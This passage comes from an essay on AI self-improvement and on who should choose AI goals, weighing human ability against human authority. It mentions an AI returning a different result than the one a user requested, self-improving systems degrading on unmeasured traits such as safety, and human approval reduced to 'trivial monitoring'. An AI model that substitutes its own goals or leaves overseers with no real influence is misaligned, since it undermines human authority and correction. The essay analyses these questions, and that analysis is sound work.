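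Such methods help to establish that a score has really improved, but not that it measures what people want. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out something important, such as safety, self-improvement could make an AI system's behaviour worse in that respect with each generation. In their experiment, people chose the benchmarks and fixed the rules for selecting which versions to modify. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems can even edit the procedure they use to improve themselves. Lu proves that this doesn't enable them to solve undecidable problems, but the proof doesn't limit how much they can improve at practical tasks. No theorem prevents them from writing their own benchmarks, either.

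### Wolfram on choosing what to pursue

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram expects that choosing what to pursue will remain a human job. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if running it step by step is about the quickest way to find out what it will do. The 2023 essay *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* argues that irreducibility guarantees an endless supply of surprises and new things to invent, that somebody has to choose which of them are worth pursuing, and that no computation can identify one choice as the right one in the abstract.

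Irreducibility supports the claim that there will always be more to discover, but, as with compilers, that doesn't mean people will make the discoveries. It also limits people as much as machines, since nobody can foresee the outcome of an irreducible process by thinking about it.

Machines can choose goals as well. A program can pick one at random, infer one from what people have valued in the past, or switch to a side question that looks more promising than the original. Claude did the last of these when Sumner requested one result about the Riemann hypothesis and it returned a different one. If Wolfram is right that no goal is objectively correct, a goal is no more or less correct because a machine chose it rather than a human. The remaining question is who should choose, which computability theory doesn't address.

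### Ability and authority

People who defend a human role often give reasons about ability and reasons about authority without distinguishing them. *Problem Reductions at Scale* (2026), an April paper on using AI agents to build software for hard computational problems, lists four tasks that must stay with humans: choosing what to work on, verifying that an algorithm is correct, constructing standard examples, and authorising changes to the code. The paper justifies human verification by the weakness of AI reasoning, noting that research-level mathematics remained "largely unsolved". That is a claim about ability, and by December AI systems had proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled several other famous problems. The paper justifies human authorisation on the grounds that a person must be responsible for a security-critical step. This is mainly a claim about authority, and better AI doesn't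 refute it.

If a program could predict with 99.9% accuracy whether a patient would agree to an operation, it would be, in Lu's terms, another source for the patient's choice, and the surgeon would hardly need the patient for information. Most people would still expect the surgeon to ask, because the surgeon needs the patient's permission, which a prediction can't give. Li and colleagues similarly write that clarifying what somebody already wants supplies information, but setting or changing a goal requires authority.

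A person can have authority but very little influence, because authority doesn't depend on ability. Suppose an AI system proposes its own goals and a manager approves each one with a click. The manager has the authority to refuse. But if refusing only stops the system, and no answer from the manager can change what it proposes next, then this is trivial monitoring by Chiodo and colleagues' definition.
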